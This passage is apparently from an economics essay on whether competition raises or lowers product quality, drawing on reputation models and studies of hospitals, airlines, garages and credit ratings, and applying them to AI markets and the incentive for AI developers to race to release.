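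If competition pushes the price down to cost, the seller earns no margin and always gains by cheating. Klein and Leffler conclude that customers would foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality, the one level they can verify. Careful firms then could not sell a better product, even to people willing to pay what it costs. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) shows that the higher price of good products also repays sellers for what they invested in building a reputation. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) shows that sellers who choose their quality once and for all choose lower quality than they would if buyers were fully informed, because the reward for quality comes late.

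The relevant margin is the price minus the costs the firm could still avoid. An AI laboratory has already paid to train its model, so it may earn a useful margin on each query while making no profit overall. A price war that brought prices down to the cost of running the model would remove that margin. A laboratory that expects to charge more later might still be careful, because cheating would lose it those future margins, but it has to survive long enough to earn them. If the seller in the example had an even chance of closing before each new period, its effective discount factor would fall to 0.45, and it would need a margin of 2.44 even if customers detected all cheating.

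A high margin alone does not protect buyers either. Rasmusen and Perri describe a pessimistic equilibrium in which customers expect every firm to sell low-quality products, so nobody buys and no firm has a reputation to protect. Customers must also know roughly what the product costs to make, or they cannot tell whether a price leaves enough margin. An efficient firm can help convince them that its price does by visibly spending money, for example on advertising, that it could recover only through years of repeat business.

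Large firms have some advantages in using reputation to assure buyers of quality. Klein and Leffler note that a customer's friends and family are more likely to have bought from a large firm, so news of its failures reaches its other customers sooner. A firm can also use the reputation of one product to back another. Rasmusen finds in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding* that this makes promises of quality more credible only if the firm has a monopoly on at least one of the products. For example, a company that dominates web search could risk that business on the quality of its AI assistant, but a newcomer with only an assistant could not.

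### Can the margin survive competition?

Klein and Leffler assume that no firm can win customers from its rivals by undercutting the going price. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, drops this assumption and finds that competition for customers can destroy the margin.

Suppose a firm has 20 customers and earns the minimum margin of 0.22 on each. It cuts its price by 0.10 for one period and attracts 5 more customers, who then stay. The firm loses about 1.4 in profit now but gains later profits with a present value of 10. Customers can trust the cheaper offer, because a lower price today doesn't change what the firm would save by cheating or what it would lose afterwards. Every firm has the same reason to undercut, so no price high enough to sustain quality can last.

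If the 5 new customers instead leave after one period, the firm could save 50 by cheating 25 customers, while future sales to the remaining 20 are worth only 40. Customers would expect it to cheat and would ignore the discount, so firms would gain nothing by undercutting and the margin would survive. Price cuts are therefore most dangerous to quality when they win customers who stay. Businesses that build their software around one provider's model may stay because switching is costly.

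Kranton's remedy is an organisation that both enforces standards and restrains competition. German butchers' guilds banned members from putting worm-eaten meat in sausages, and guilds also limited output, for example by banning work after nightfall. In Kranton's account, the limits on output protected the profits that made it worthwhile to obey the quality rules. But customers paid for those profits. After the American Medical Association restricted entry to medicine, doctors became better on average, and their average real incomes more than doubled in the early twentieth century.

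A few large firms might protect their margins without any formal organisation or explicit agreement, through tacit collusion in which they avoid undercutting one another. Dana and Fong (2011), in *Product quality, reputation, and market structure*, find that an oligopoly can sometimes sustain high quality when neither a monopoly nor a competitive market can. An oligopolist that cheats on quality risks both its reputation and the collusion that keeps prices high.

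For example, suppose a good product earns the whole market a profit of 10 per period and an openly inferior one earns 9. Secretly selling the inferior product at the higher price earns 22, and the discount factor is again 0.9. An honest monopolist's profits have a present value of 100. A monopolist will cheat because earning 22 once and then 9 per period has a present value of 103.

With two firms, each earns 5 per period by staying honest, which is worth 50 in total. If one cheats, a price war follows and it earns nothing from then on. Even if it took the whole market first, it would make only 22, so it stays honest. With twenty firms, an honest firm's share is worth 5 in total. It could earn almost 9 at once by openly selling the inferior product to everyone at a slightly lower price, so the tacit collusion breaks down and the margin disappears.

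This is an argument for a small number of rivals, but only in terms of quality. Customers may prefer a slightly worse product at a much lower price.

In these models, a failure proves that the seller cheated. With AI products, a failure is weaker evidence, because even a well-tested coding agent may delete the wrong file. Hörner (2002), in *Reputation and Competition*, assumes that effort makes a good result more likely without guaranteeing it, and that some firms cannot make an effort. Under these conditions, a monopolist's reputation can become so good that another failure barely damages it. Suppose that a careful firm succeeds 95 per cent of the time and an inept one 70 per cent, and that a customer initially thinks a firm is equally likely to be either. After 38 successes and 2 failures, the customer is 99.97 per cent sure that the firm is careful. One more failure lowers this only to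 99.8 per cent. The customer blames bad luck and goes on paying almost the same price, so the firm can stop trying.

Rivals solve this problem by giving customers an alternative. A customer may leave a firm because another now looks slightly more promising, even without believing that the first has become bad. In the equilibria that Hörner studies, customers leave after a single bad result, and the threat of losing them keeps capable firms working hard. Price cuts don't undermine that threat, because prices are already so low that customers would expect a firm that cut them further to stop making an effort.

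This discipline would drive most careful firms out through bad luck. A careful firm with a 95 per cent chance of success in each period has only a 36 per cent chance of avoiding failure for twenty periods. Rob and Sekiguchi (2001), in *Product Quality, Reputation and Turnover*, describe a milder version with two firms, in which a firm that disappoints customers loses sales to its rival and must lower its price, but stays in the market.

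In Hörner's model, customers can switch freely, see other firms' prices and customer bases, and recognise a bad result when they get one. This roughly fits a consumer chatbot subscriber whose chatbot is slow or keeps losing files. It doesn't fit a company that has unknowingly received code with a security hole, even if the company could easily change supplier.

Laboratory experiments suggest that both Kranton and Hörner are partly right. In *Competition fosters trust* (Huck, Lünser and Tyran, 2012), participants decided whether to trust others who could exploit them. When participants could identify their partners, the gains from trade quadrupled, but only to a third of what was possible. Letting participants choose between partners, with a little information about each, almost eliminated the trust problem.

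In *Price competition and reputation in markets for experience goods*, Huck, Lünser and Tyran also studied sellers who could compete on price. Buyers were better off with several sellers than with one. But price competition reduced the total gains from trade, because buyers paid too little attention to sellers' records. Quality also fell when the experimenters fixed prices too low. In an earlier version of the study, Huck, Ruchala and Tyran found that traded quality was highest with several sellers and a regulated price between the oligopoly and monopoly levels.

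Buyers in these experiments eventually found out what they had bought. Dulleck and colleagues instead tested credence goods, whose quality buyers often cannot judge even after purchase. In their experiment with 936 participants, reputation had little influence. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but it did not make the market more efficient unless sellers were liable for failing to solve the customer's problem. A reputation for good medical advice, from a person or a model, therefore protects buyers less than a reputation for good wine, which buyers can judge by tasting it.

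### When firms share a reputation

The discussion so far has assumed that each firm has its own reputation, but firms can also share one. After the Three Mile Island accident, the public lost confidence in the whole nuclear power industry. *Equilibrium and Welfare in a Model of Torts with Industry Reputation Effects* (Baniak and Grajzl, 2012) analyses what happens when one firm's accident makes every firm lose customers. Care then becomes a public good, because it benefits all the firms but only the firm that takes it bears the expense.

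Suppose there are ten firms, each with a 10 per cent chance of an accident that it could prevent by spending 5. Every accident costs each of the ten firms 20 in lost business, and there is no liability. Taking care would save a firm only 2 on average (10 per cent of 20), less than the 5 it would have to spend, so it does nothing, even though its care would save the industry 20 on average. If no firm takes care, each expects to lose 20, which they could all have avoided by spending 5 each.

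Concentration helps in this case. If two firms each ran five of the ten operations, an accident would cost each firm 100. Preventing one would save its owner 10 on average, so both firms would pay for the precaution.

Sometimes only part of the industry takes care, because a second accident often does more damage than the first. Suppose the first accident costs each of the ten firms 40, the second a further 80 and the third a further 120. A firm then saves 4 by taking care, plus 0.4 for each other firm that is careless. Taking care is worth its cost if three others are careless, when it saves 5.2, but not if only two are, when it saves 4.8. So seven of the ten firms take care and three rely on them, even though all ten are identical.

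Baniak, Grajzl and Guse (2014), in *Producer Liability and Competition Policy*, extend the analysis to oligopolies whose customers cannot tell one firm's safety from another's. Precaution then depends on market structure, unlike in the usual model of product liability, and limiting the number of firms can sometimes benefit society. However, Baniak and Grajzl also cite earlier research suggesting that concentrated industries may be able to use market power to resist public pressure. Neeman, Öry and Yu (2019), in *The benefit of collective reputation*, also complicate the case for fewer firms. They find that a shared brand encourages free-riding in the long run but makes firms less tempted to exploit a good name in the short run.

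How far AI companies share a reputation depends on whether customers know whose model they are using. A programmer who chooses between models by name can blame the right one, but a patient who gets bad advice from a hospital's app may not know whose model it runs on, and may conclude that AI is unreliable. In *Markets with Untraceable Goods of Unknown Quality*, McQuade, Salant and Winfree (2009) analyse this problem for fruit, vegetables and imported goods when customers cannot identify the producer. They find that minimum quality standards make such markets work better.

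### Audits, benchmarks and incident reports

Any check that makes cheating easier to detect reduces the margin a seller needs to have no reason to cheat. Suppose customers alone would detect cheating in one period in fifty, which requires a margin of 11.11. An auditor who inspects the product one period in four, and finds the problem in half of those inspections, raises the probability of detection from 2 per cent to about 14 per cent and lowers the required margin to 1.56. If the auditor inspects every period, the margin falls to 0.44. Even a mediocre audit can therefore let sellers compete much harder on price without giving them a reason to cheat.

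But the auditor has to find real problems. If the seller knows in advance what the auditor will test and prepares for it, the auditor might find the problem only 5 per cent of the time. Inspecting every period would then reduce the necessary margin only to 3.22.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with known answers, let buyers check part of a model's quality before paying. But a developer can train its model on the published tasks and raise the score without making the model more reliable. Leaderboards based on users' votes can reward answers that please users without being correct. Neither helps buyers much with a credence good unless an expert has established the right answers.

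In one version of Erlei's experiment, customers could verify which treatment they had received, but this did not ensure that they received the one they needed. Verification did not make markets between people more efficient. When customers could verify treatment, models that had seen data from earlier human games set sensible prices and attracted more customers, but often gave them the basic treatment when they needed the thorough one. Similarly, an audit might confirm that a provider used the model it advertised without showing whether that model was good enough for the customer's problem.

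Erlei describes a field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) in which online ratings improved the service customers received, but letting customers diagnose their own problems did not. But Arbel (2020) argues in *Reputation Failure* that reviews and rankings are public goods. Someone who documents a chatbot's mistake gets little from it, while everyone who reads the report benefits, so people write too few reviews.

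Compulsory incident reports would overcome this, but they should include figures on use, because a provider with 900 million users will have a hundred times as many incidents as an equally reliable one with 9 million. If reporting is voluntary, a provider that publishes its failures looks worse than one that hides them. Regulators could encourage reporting by keeping providers' names secret, but then the public could only blame the industry as a whole, and each provider would have less reason to take care.

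With AI, a provider can also disclose the objective it has given the system. Erlei let human experts hand their decisions to a language model and choose its objective. Many told it to maximise the total benefit to expert and customer, while others told it to maximise their own profit. When customers could see the objective, they favoured experts who had chosen the total benefit, and markets outperformed those with only human experts. When the objective was hidden, the improvement disappeared. Erlei suggests that regulation may be needed to make such disclosures believable. An auditor could read a model's instructions fairly easily, but would still have to test whether the model follows them.

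## What happened to quality in other industries when competition changed?

Economists have tested these theories in markets where quality can be measured, using data on deaths after heart attacks, late flights, empty supermarket shelves, and cars that fail an emissions test. The main difficulty is that quality also affects competition. A hospital known for good surgery attracts patients from neighbouring towns and may drive weaker hospitals out of business, so a market can become concentrated because its leading supplier is good. A simple comparison of concentrated and unconcentrated markets would then make it look as though concentration had improved quality. The more convincing studies rely on differences in competition caused by something unrelated to suppliers' quality, such as a new law, the arrival of a national chain, or where earlier generations built hospitals.

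### Hospitals that could not compete on price

Researchers often use heart attacks to test hospital quality, because doctors can identify them fairly reliably and good treatment saves lives. In *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?*, Kessler and McClellan (1999) studied elderly Americans outside rural areas who had heart attacks between 1985 and 1994. Medicare, the government's insurance programme for the elderly, paid hospitals a largely fixed price for each admission, so a hospital could not attract these patients by charging less.

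To keep hospital quality from affecting their measure of competition, Kessler and McClellan first estimated how distance and patients' age, sex and race affected the choice of hospital. They then predicted how many patients each hospital would attract based on those factors alone, and calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index from the predictions. If a hospital draws patients from far away because it is excellent, this version of the index doesn't change.

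From 1991, patients in the quarter of areas with the least hospital competition were 1.46 percentage points more likely to die within a year than patients in the quarter with the most, and their treatment cost 8 per cent more. The index of hospital concentration, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.635 in the least competitive areas, roughly equivalent to one or two equal-sized hospitals, and 0.177 in the most competitive, roughly equivalent to five or six.

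In the 1980s, by contrast, treatment cost more in competitive areas, and although fewer patients died there, the difference was mostly too small to rule out chance. Kessler and McClellan attribute part of the change to the growth of managed care, in which insurers bargain with hospitals and question expensive treatment. The rest is unexplained, which is a reason for caution about applying the later result elsewhere. The findings also depend on how competition is measured. With the conventional index, calculated from where patients actually went, competition appeared to raise costs in both decades.

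England provided a sharper test in January 2006, when the National Health Service (NHS), which treats patients free of charge, began requiring family doctors to offer patients who needed planned treatment a choice of five hospitals. Until then, most patients had gone to their local hospital. The government also set a fixed price for each procedure, paid it to whichever hospital the patient chose, and published waiting times and, later, death rates. The reform put hospitals with several others nearby at greater risk of losing patients than hospitals in remote areas.

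*Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) used the records of 433,325 heart-attack patients from 2002 to 2008 to compare areas with more and less choice, before and after the reform. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any gap that already existed between the areas. It works if death rates would have kept changing at the same rate in all areas without the reform, and they had fallen in parallel before it. Afterwards, the death rate fell faster where patients had more choice, by an extra 0.31 percentage points a year for each standard deviation of competition, a measure of how much areas typically differ. This means that an area with four equal-sized hospitals improved by 0.39 points a year more than an area with two. The extra improvement was substantial, given that the national share of patients who died within 30 days fell by about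 0.6 points a year over the period, from 15.6 to 12.0 per cent.

A second study, *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010), reached a similar estimate with different data. It compared 162 hospitals in 2003 and 2007. A 10 per cent fall in the concentration index went with a 2.46 per cent fall in heart-attack deaths, which would take the average rate from 13.2 to about 12.9 per cent. Patients also went home slightly sooner, and hospitals spent no more. The same comparison for 2001 and 2003, before the reform, found no effect, as one would hope if the reform caused the later fall. The study also found no effect on waiting times or on infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, so its results don't show that competition improved everything hospitals did.

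People having a heart attack do not compare hospitals, so the effect must have been indirect. The reform made hospitals compete for planned operations such as hip replacements. Both teams argue that a hospital that improves its management to win those patients will also treat emergencies better. Cooper and colleagues cite research finding that NHS hospitals with more rivals were better managed, and that better-managed hospitals had lower heart-attack mortality. Microeconomic Insights' *Hospital competition and patient choice can improve healthcare quality* describes a more direct test using heart-bypass surgery, which patients can plan. Once bypass patients could choose their hospital, they responded more to differences in quality, and mortality fell.

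Few patients have the same operation twice, so they are poor judges of a surgeon. But a family doctor refers many patients for the same operation and sees how they fare, so the doctor can act as the repeat customer on whom reputation depends. Gaynor and colleagues found signs that this worked. After the reform, people travelled further to reach hospitals with low death rates, and these hospitals gained more patients than those with high death rates.

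One critic of the English results, writing for the Health Foundation, a British charity, doubts that routine hospital records identify heart attacks reliably or fully account for how ill each hospital's patients were, and concludes that competition had a marginal benefit at best. The extra improvement was also uneven over time. When Cooper and colleagues let the effect vary from year to year, they found that most of it came in 2007. In *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018) extended the data to 2010 and added stroke and hip fracture. They also separated patients by detailed diagnosis, because an average for all heart attacks can hide changes in the mix of mild and severe cases.

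Gaynor and colleagues explain that when prices are fixed, hospitals compete for patients by raising quality only if the price exceeds the cost of treating one more patient. Otherwise each new patient brings a loss. Cooper and colleagues cite a study of Californian hospitals in which competition increased deaths among Medicare patients, possibly because Medicare paid too little for their treatment. They also cite research in which cuts in Medicare's payments raised mortality, most of all in competitive markets. Both findings fit Huck, Lünser and Tyran's laboratory result on prices fixed too low.

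### Hospitals that competed on price as well

The NHS had tried competition once before, with the opposite result. From 1991, health authorities and some family doctors bought hospital care for patients, usually through annual contracts, and hospitals could negotiate over price. Buyers knew prices and waiting times but much less about whether patients survived, because the government did not publish hospital death rates until 1999.

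*Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2000) found higher death rates after heart attacks at hospitals with more rivals within travelling distance. The effect was small. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of competition raised a hospital's death rate by about a fifth of the typical variation between hospitals.

This comparison covered a single point in time, and areas with many hospitals are often inner cities with poorer and sicker residents. Propper and colleagues controlled for such differences, but some may have remained. *Competition and quality*, a later study by Propper, Burgess and Gossage, therefore used both changes over time and differences between places. Competition was again associated with more deaths, but also with shorter waits. The researchers concluded that hospitals under competitive pressure had neglected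 aspects of quality that nobody measured.

That finding illustrates a danger that a single measure of quality can hide. A hospital has limited staff and hours, so if buyers reward short waits, a manager can move resources from the cardiac ward to shortening the waiting list. The hospital's visible performance then improves while its patients' outcomes get worse.

Several things changed between the two English episodes, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of price competition. Within a few years of 2006, the government fixed prices, published more information and gave patients a choice of hospital. Any of these changes could have turned competition from harmful to helpful. Fixing prices might have achieved little if death rates had stayed secret, or publishing the rates might have been enough even if hospitals could still negotiate prices. The studies cannot separate these explanations,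 which imply different policies for markets where a regulator would not want to set prices.

### Mergers of hospitals and dialysis clinics

A merger reduces competition when it joins rivals, but it also puts a new owner in charge. *Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (Beaulieu, Dafny and colleagues, 2020) compared 246 American hospitals that changed hands between 2009 and 2013 with 1,986 that did not. Patients' ratings of their experience fell slightly at the acquired hospitals. According to Edan Stanley's report on the study, the decline was 0.17 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.26. If ratings follow a bell curve, that would move a median hospital to about the 43rd percentile.

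Deaths and readmissions showed little or no change. The acquired hospitals improved on a measure of whether staff followed recommended procedures, but the improvement began before the sale, so it cannot be attributed to the new owners. These results give little support to buyers' promises that consolidation would improve care. The study is less informative about competition, because a hospital bought by a distant chain has as many local rivals as before. Averaging such deals with mergers between neighbours could hide an effect of lost competition.

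Dialysis clinics, which clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, show how much quality can depend on the new owner. Over three decades, the share of American clinics that were independently owned fell from 86 to 21 per cent, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How acquisitions affect firm behavior and performance*. In *How Acquisitions Affect Firm Behavior and Performance*, Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues (2018) followed nearly a million patients and about 1,200 independent clinics that large chains bought. After a purchase, the clinic gave patients larger doses of drugs that Medicare paid well for, replaced skilled nurses with less-skilled technicians, and put fewer patients on the kidney transplant waiting list. Medicare's payments to the clinic also rose.

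All of these changes make commercial sense. A bigger dose earned more, a technician costs less than a nurse, and a patient who receives a new kidney no longer needs dialysis. Eliason and colleagues conclude that acquisitions can harm patients because the chain spreads its strategy to the clinics it buys, whether or not competition falls. A merger screen based only on changes in market share would miss this harm. As is usual with such comparisons, the chains may have picked clinics that were about to change anyway, but the acquired clinics adopted their buyers' particular practices.

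Medicare set the prices for dialysis too, so fixed prices do not guarantee the good results of England's 2006 reform. An English hospital received a set amount for a hip replacement and needed more patients to earn more, but a dialysis clinic could raise its income by treating the same patient differently.

### Empty shelves and late flights

Shoppers notice immediately when a supermarket has run out of milk, and they can go elsewhere the following week, so one would expect competition to reduce shortages. *Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry* (Matsa, 2011) used the records behind the US consumer price index to see which products were missing from which stores. Stores with more competition ran out of things less often, and competition from Walmart reduced shortages at large chains by about a third. However, Walmart chose its own locations, and stores in those places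 may already have been improving.

*The Competitive Effects of Entry* uses eleven years of weekly grocery transactions and finds that a new Walmart within a mile cut an existing supermarket's revenue by 16 per cent but did not change its prices. If supermarkets do not respond to Walmart by cutting prices, stocking their shelves reliably is one of the few ways left to keep customers.

Busso and Galiani's *The Causal Effect of Competition on Prices and Quality* is the only study discussed here that randomised where new competitors entered. It randomised the entry of 61 shops across 72 markets in the Dominican Republic that served families receiving a government cash benefit. Six months later, prices had fallen by 2 to 6 per cent and reported service quality had improved. Random assignment rules out the possibility that the new shops chose markets that were already improving. However, the quality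 measure relied on what people reported, and six months gave shops little time to build or lose a reputation.

The evidence on airlines is more divided. *Competition and Service Quality in the U.S. Airline Industry* (Mazzeo, 2003) found that delays on U.S. flights in 2000 were more common and longer on routes with less competition. *Reductions in Competition Increase Airline Flight Delays and Cancellations* (U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2014) came to the same conclusion. But routes also differ in other ways. A route with one airline often leads to that airline's hub, and crowding at the hub might cause delays regardless of how many airlines fly there.

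*Do Incumbents Improve Service Quality in Response to Entry?* (Prince and Simon, 2015) instead examined how the airlines already flying a route responded when Southwest, a low-cost airline with a good record for punctuality, entered it or seemed likely to. They became less punctual. In the first year after Southwest entered, the share of the incumbents' flights that landed at least 15 minutes late rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points (Dawn, 2014).

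Prince and Simon suggest two explanations. The established airlines may have cut costs to match Southwest's fares, for example by keeping fewer spare aircraft and crews. Or they may have left the passengers who cared most about punctuality to Southwest and concentrated on others. The second explanation would be less worrying, because those passengers would have a better choice than before. The study's design is stronger than a comparison of routes, though Southwest may have chosen routes where traffic was about to grow and cause delays anyway.

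*Product Quality Choices and Competition* (2019) measures a different kind of quality and finds that the large network airlines responded to low-cost rivals by adding space between seats and offering more first-class and business-class seats. The paper presents this as contrary to Prince and Simon's result on delays, but both can be true. Airlines can advertise extra space and charge for it, whereas passengers discover a delay only after they have paid and may blame it on the weather.

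The information customers see when they choose can change. Travel agents' computers used to list the shortest flights first, so airlines competed to schedule short flights. Websites made price more prominent. Ater and Orlov (2012) studied the effect of this change using the uneven spread of the Internet across the United States between 1997 and 2007. As more passengers gained access, airlines scheduled longer flight times, and delays increased despite the longer schedules. The effect on scheduled times was larger on competitive routes without low-cost carriers, where rivalry was still strong but airlines had less to gain than before from being quick. Airport congestion could also explain the results if Internet access grew fastest in places where congestion was getting worse, but the results fit what the English hospitals did with waiting times.

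An industry can also become more concentrated nationally while individual customers gain more companies to choose from. ITIF's *Comments to the Departments of Justice and Transportation Regarding Competition* (2025) argues that this happened to American airlines after the mergers that the Justice Department approved between 2008 and 2014. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, accepts that service got worse but denies that consolidation was the cause, because it finds that competition on individual routes increased. It is right that a passenger flying from Denver to Boston gains nothing from an airline that serves only Florida, but its comments are one side of a policy dispute and don't settle why service declined.

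### Security patches

Software security is harder for customers to judge than flight punctuality, because they usually cannot see a flaw until somebody exploits or announces it. Several companies' products often share the same flaw, for instance because they use the same code. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) used these shared flaws to measure competition, counting how many of the companies affected by each flaw sold rival products and how many operated in other markets. They then examined how long each company took to release a repair.

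Companies hurried to repair a security flaw when their rivals shared it, and also when companies in unrelated markets did. A company has reason to hurry when its rivals have the same flaw, since customers can compare their responses. Companies in unrelated markets probably matter because once one of them publishes its repair, attackers can study it and learn how to exploit everyone who has not yet fixed the flaw. The published repair also reveals the flaw to each company's customers, who can then see whether the company is slow to fix it.

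Repair time measures only part of security, because a company could fix flaws quickly and still sell products with many of them. A flaw that affects many companies may also attract more publicity or be more dangerous, in which case they would all have hurried even without competition. Arora and colleagues' evidence is therefore better on how firms respond to a known problem than on how much they spend to prevent one.

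By contrast, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) found that web browser makers generally fixed security flaws faster when the market was more concentrated. One plausible reason is the advantage of scale in Daughety and Reinganum's model. A browser maker writes a patch once, however many people install it, and although browsers are free, each user it keeps brings in more advertising revenue. But there are only a few major browsers, and their makers differ in much besides market share. Google, for example, would have money and skilled engineers for security even in a less concentrated market.

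### Customers who prefer a lenient supplier

In all the cases so far, customers wanted better quality, even if it was hard to see. The owner of an old car, by contrast, wants it to pass its emissions test regardless of how much it pollutes, because a failure means a repair bill while the pollution mostly affects other people. A garage that tests honestly may therefore lose customers to other garages.

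*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 American garages. Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. The garages needed repeat business, like the honest sellers in Klein and Leffler's account, but they earned it through a reputation for being lax.

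Garages with many rivals might have higher pass rates because they serve areas with newer, cleaner cars, but other evidence makes leniency more plausible. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that the number of cars drops suddenly once results exceed the legal limit, as expected if testers lowered results that were slightly too high. When the state tightened the limit, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed straight away. These findings show manipulation, but they don't show that competition caused it.

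*Customer-Driven Misconduct* also notes that competition encourages this kind of misconduct especially when firms can't compete freely on price. In English hospitals, fixed prices seem to have directed competition towards better care. Garages that aren't allowed to offer a cheaper test have a similar reason to compete on something else their customers value, which is a pass. Fixing prices strengthens competition on whatever else customers want, so it can save hospital patients' lives but can also increase air pollution by encouraging garages to pass cars that should fail.

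Carmakers face a related temptation, because buyers benefit more directly from power and low prices than from low emissions. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that compared emissions standards with what cars actually emitted. The researchers measured competition by each manufacturer's market share and the number of similar models available to buyers, and found more cheating where competition was fiercer. They could not rely on laboratory results, because Volkswagen had installed devices that detected when a car was being tested and changed how it ran. As with the garages, this is a statistical association, and manufacturers in crowded segments may differ from others in their technology as well as their incentives.

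Credit ratings have a similar structure. A company that wants to borrow usually pays an agency to rate its bonds, and it prefers a high rating. Investors use the rating and lose money if it is too generous. For decades, Moody's and S&P dominated this business, and politicians called for more competition. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the older agencies' ratings went up. Those ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded, and worse at predicting which companies would default.

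The last two changes are important because higher ratings alone might have meant that companies had become safer. If so, the ratings should have predicted defaults as well as before. But Fitch may have grown most in industries that were changing for other reasons, and *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examines the result with this problem in mind. The paper contrasts two views that are still in dispute. One is that agencies don't inflate ratings because they want to protect their reputations, and the other is that they do because the companies they rate are also their customers.

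Credit ratings of governments suggest that the effect of competition also depends on who the rival is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers 2000 to 2016 and finds that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Greater regulatory pressure weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win business. Predicting whether standards will fall therefore requires knowing how competitors try to win customers and whether anyone checks the quality of their work, as well as how many competitors there are.

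### Which of these markets resemble AI?

The studies suggest that competition improves the aspects of quality that the person choosing the supplier wants and can see. It can damage quality that this person can't see, particularly when rivals also compete on price, and it can harm people whose interests conflict with the customer's. There are exceptions, since established airlines became less punctual when Southwest arrived, even though passengers can look up punctuality records, and browsers appear to have benefited from concentration. Most of the measured effects are modest, and none of the studies implies that moving from three suppliers to four would transform a product.

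Some failures of AI products are much like an empty supermarket shelf. If a chatbot is offline or takes a minute to answer, its users know at once and can try another. The supermarket evidence is a good guide to failures of this kind, and it supports more competition.

Hidden errors, such as a misread clause in a contract, are more like heart-attack care. English hospitals improved when family doctors could see the results of many referrals, the government published death rates, and prices were fixed. Some AI buyers can partly fill the family doctor's role. A large firm, for example, can test several models on thousands of its own documents. But AI prices are not fixed, and buyers can compare the price and speed of models far more easily than their rate of subtle mistakes. This makes the AI market closer to the English hospital market of the 1990s, when waiting times improved but survival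 did not.

Security flaws in AI systems often resemble those that Arora and colleagues studied, because many products run on the same model or open-source code. Unlike the software companies in that study, a provider that runs its model on its own servers can fix the model for everyone at once, without waiting for customers to install anything. Its incentive to do so still depends partly on someone making the flaw public.

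The emissions tests resemble AI when a user wants help that would harm someone else, as when a scammer looks for the model that refuses the least. But nearly every driver wants to pass an emissions test, while most AI users are not scammers, and a provider that refuses such requests loses little revenue. The credit-rating case is a closer match when a developer chooses and pays the company that audits its model. More auditors would then give the developer more chances to find a lenient one, so competition among auditors could make audits less informative even if developers had strong reasons to compete on safety.

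This evidence supports only limited conclusions about AI. Hospitals, supermarkets and garages compete locally, so researchers can compare hundreds of separate markets, some with many rivals and some with few. The leading general-purpose models compete in what is close to a single world market. If a model provider closed or two merged, the change would affect nearly every customer at about the same time, leaving researchers no unaffected market for comparison.

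## Does competition push AI developers to release too early?

Hospitals and garages compete mainly over how good, cheap or lenient their service is. AI developers also compete over timing, because a developer that spends an extra three months testing a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. If the rival's less-tested model causes harm, much of the damage may fall on people who are not customers of either company. The main argument for having fewer developers is that rewards for being first, combined with harm to third parties, can make every developer release sooner than all of them would prefer.

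### Racing for a single prize

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) gave an early version of the argument in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e is the teams' enmity towards one another. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

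If no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s·e more than losing. It also adds a risk ε of disaster, but only if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. The two effects balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en). Safety falls as the number of teams grows because a team's own caution matters only if it wins, and more rivals make that less likely. If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

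Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each learns its own capability. Extra teams can sometimes reduce the risk. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners (μ = 5, with e = 0.5), going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 to 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

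In this model, only one developer succeeds. Commercial developers usually share a market, so their incentive to hurry depends on how much of that market the first to release keeps.

### Two firms that would both rather wait

Suppose two developers have built similar systems. There is an 80% chance that both are safe; otherwise, neither is. A few months of testing would reveal which. The market for a safe system is worth 10. A developer that releases before testing loses 1 on average in those months, because it can expect to pay more in compensation than it earns. If both release at the same time, they share the market equally, but if one releases first, it keeps 7 of the 10.

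If both firms wait, each expects 0.8 × 5 = 4. If both release early, each expects 4 − 1 = 3. If only one releases early, it expects 0.8 × 7 − 1 = 4.6 and its rival expects 0.8 × 3 = 2.4.

| A firm's expected profit | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| 7–3 split: firm waits | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 7–3 split: firm releases early | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 6–4 split: firm waits | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 6–4 split: firm releases early | 3.8 | 3.0 |

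With a 7–3 split, a firm gains 0.6 by releasing early whatever its rival does, so both release early and earn 3 each instead of 4. With a 6–4 split, a firm loses 0.2 by releasing early, so both wait. Both firms switch to releasing early when the first firm's share passes 62.5 per cent. A sole developer would wait, since it would earn 8 instead of 7.

These figures include only the harm that the firms pay for. Uncompensated harm makes early release worse for society but gives the firms no extra reason to wait.

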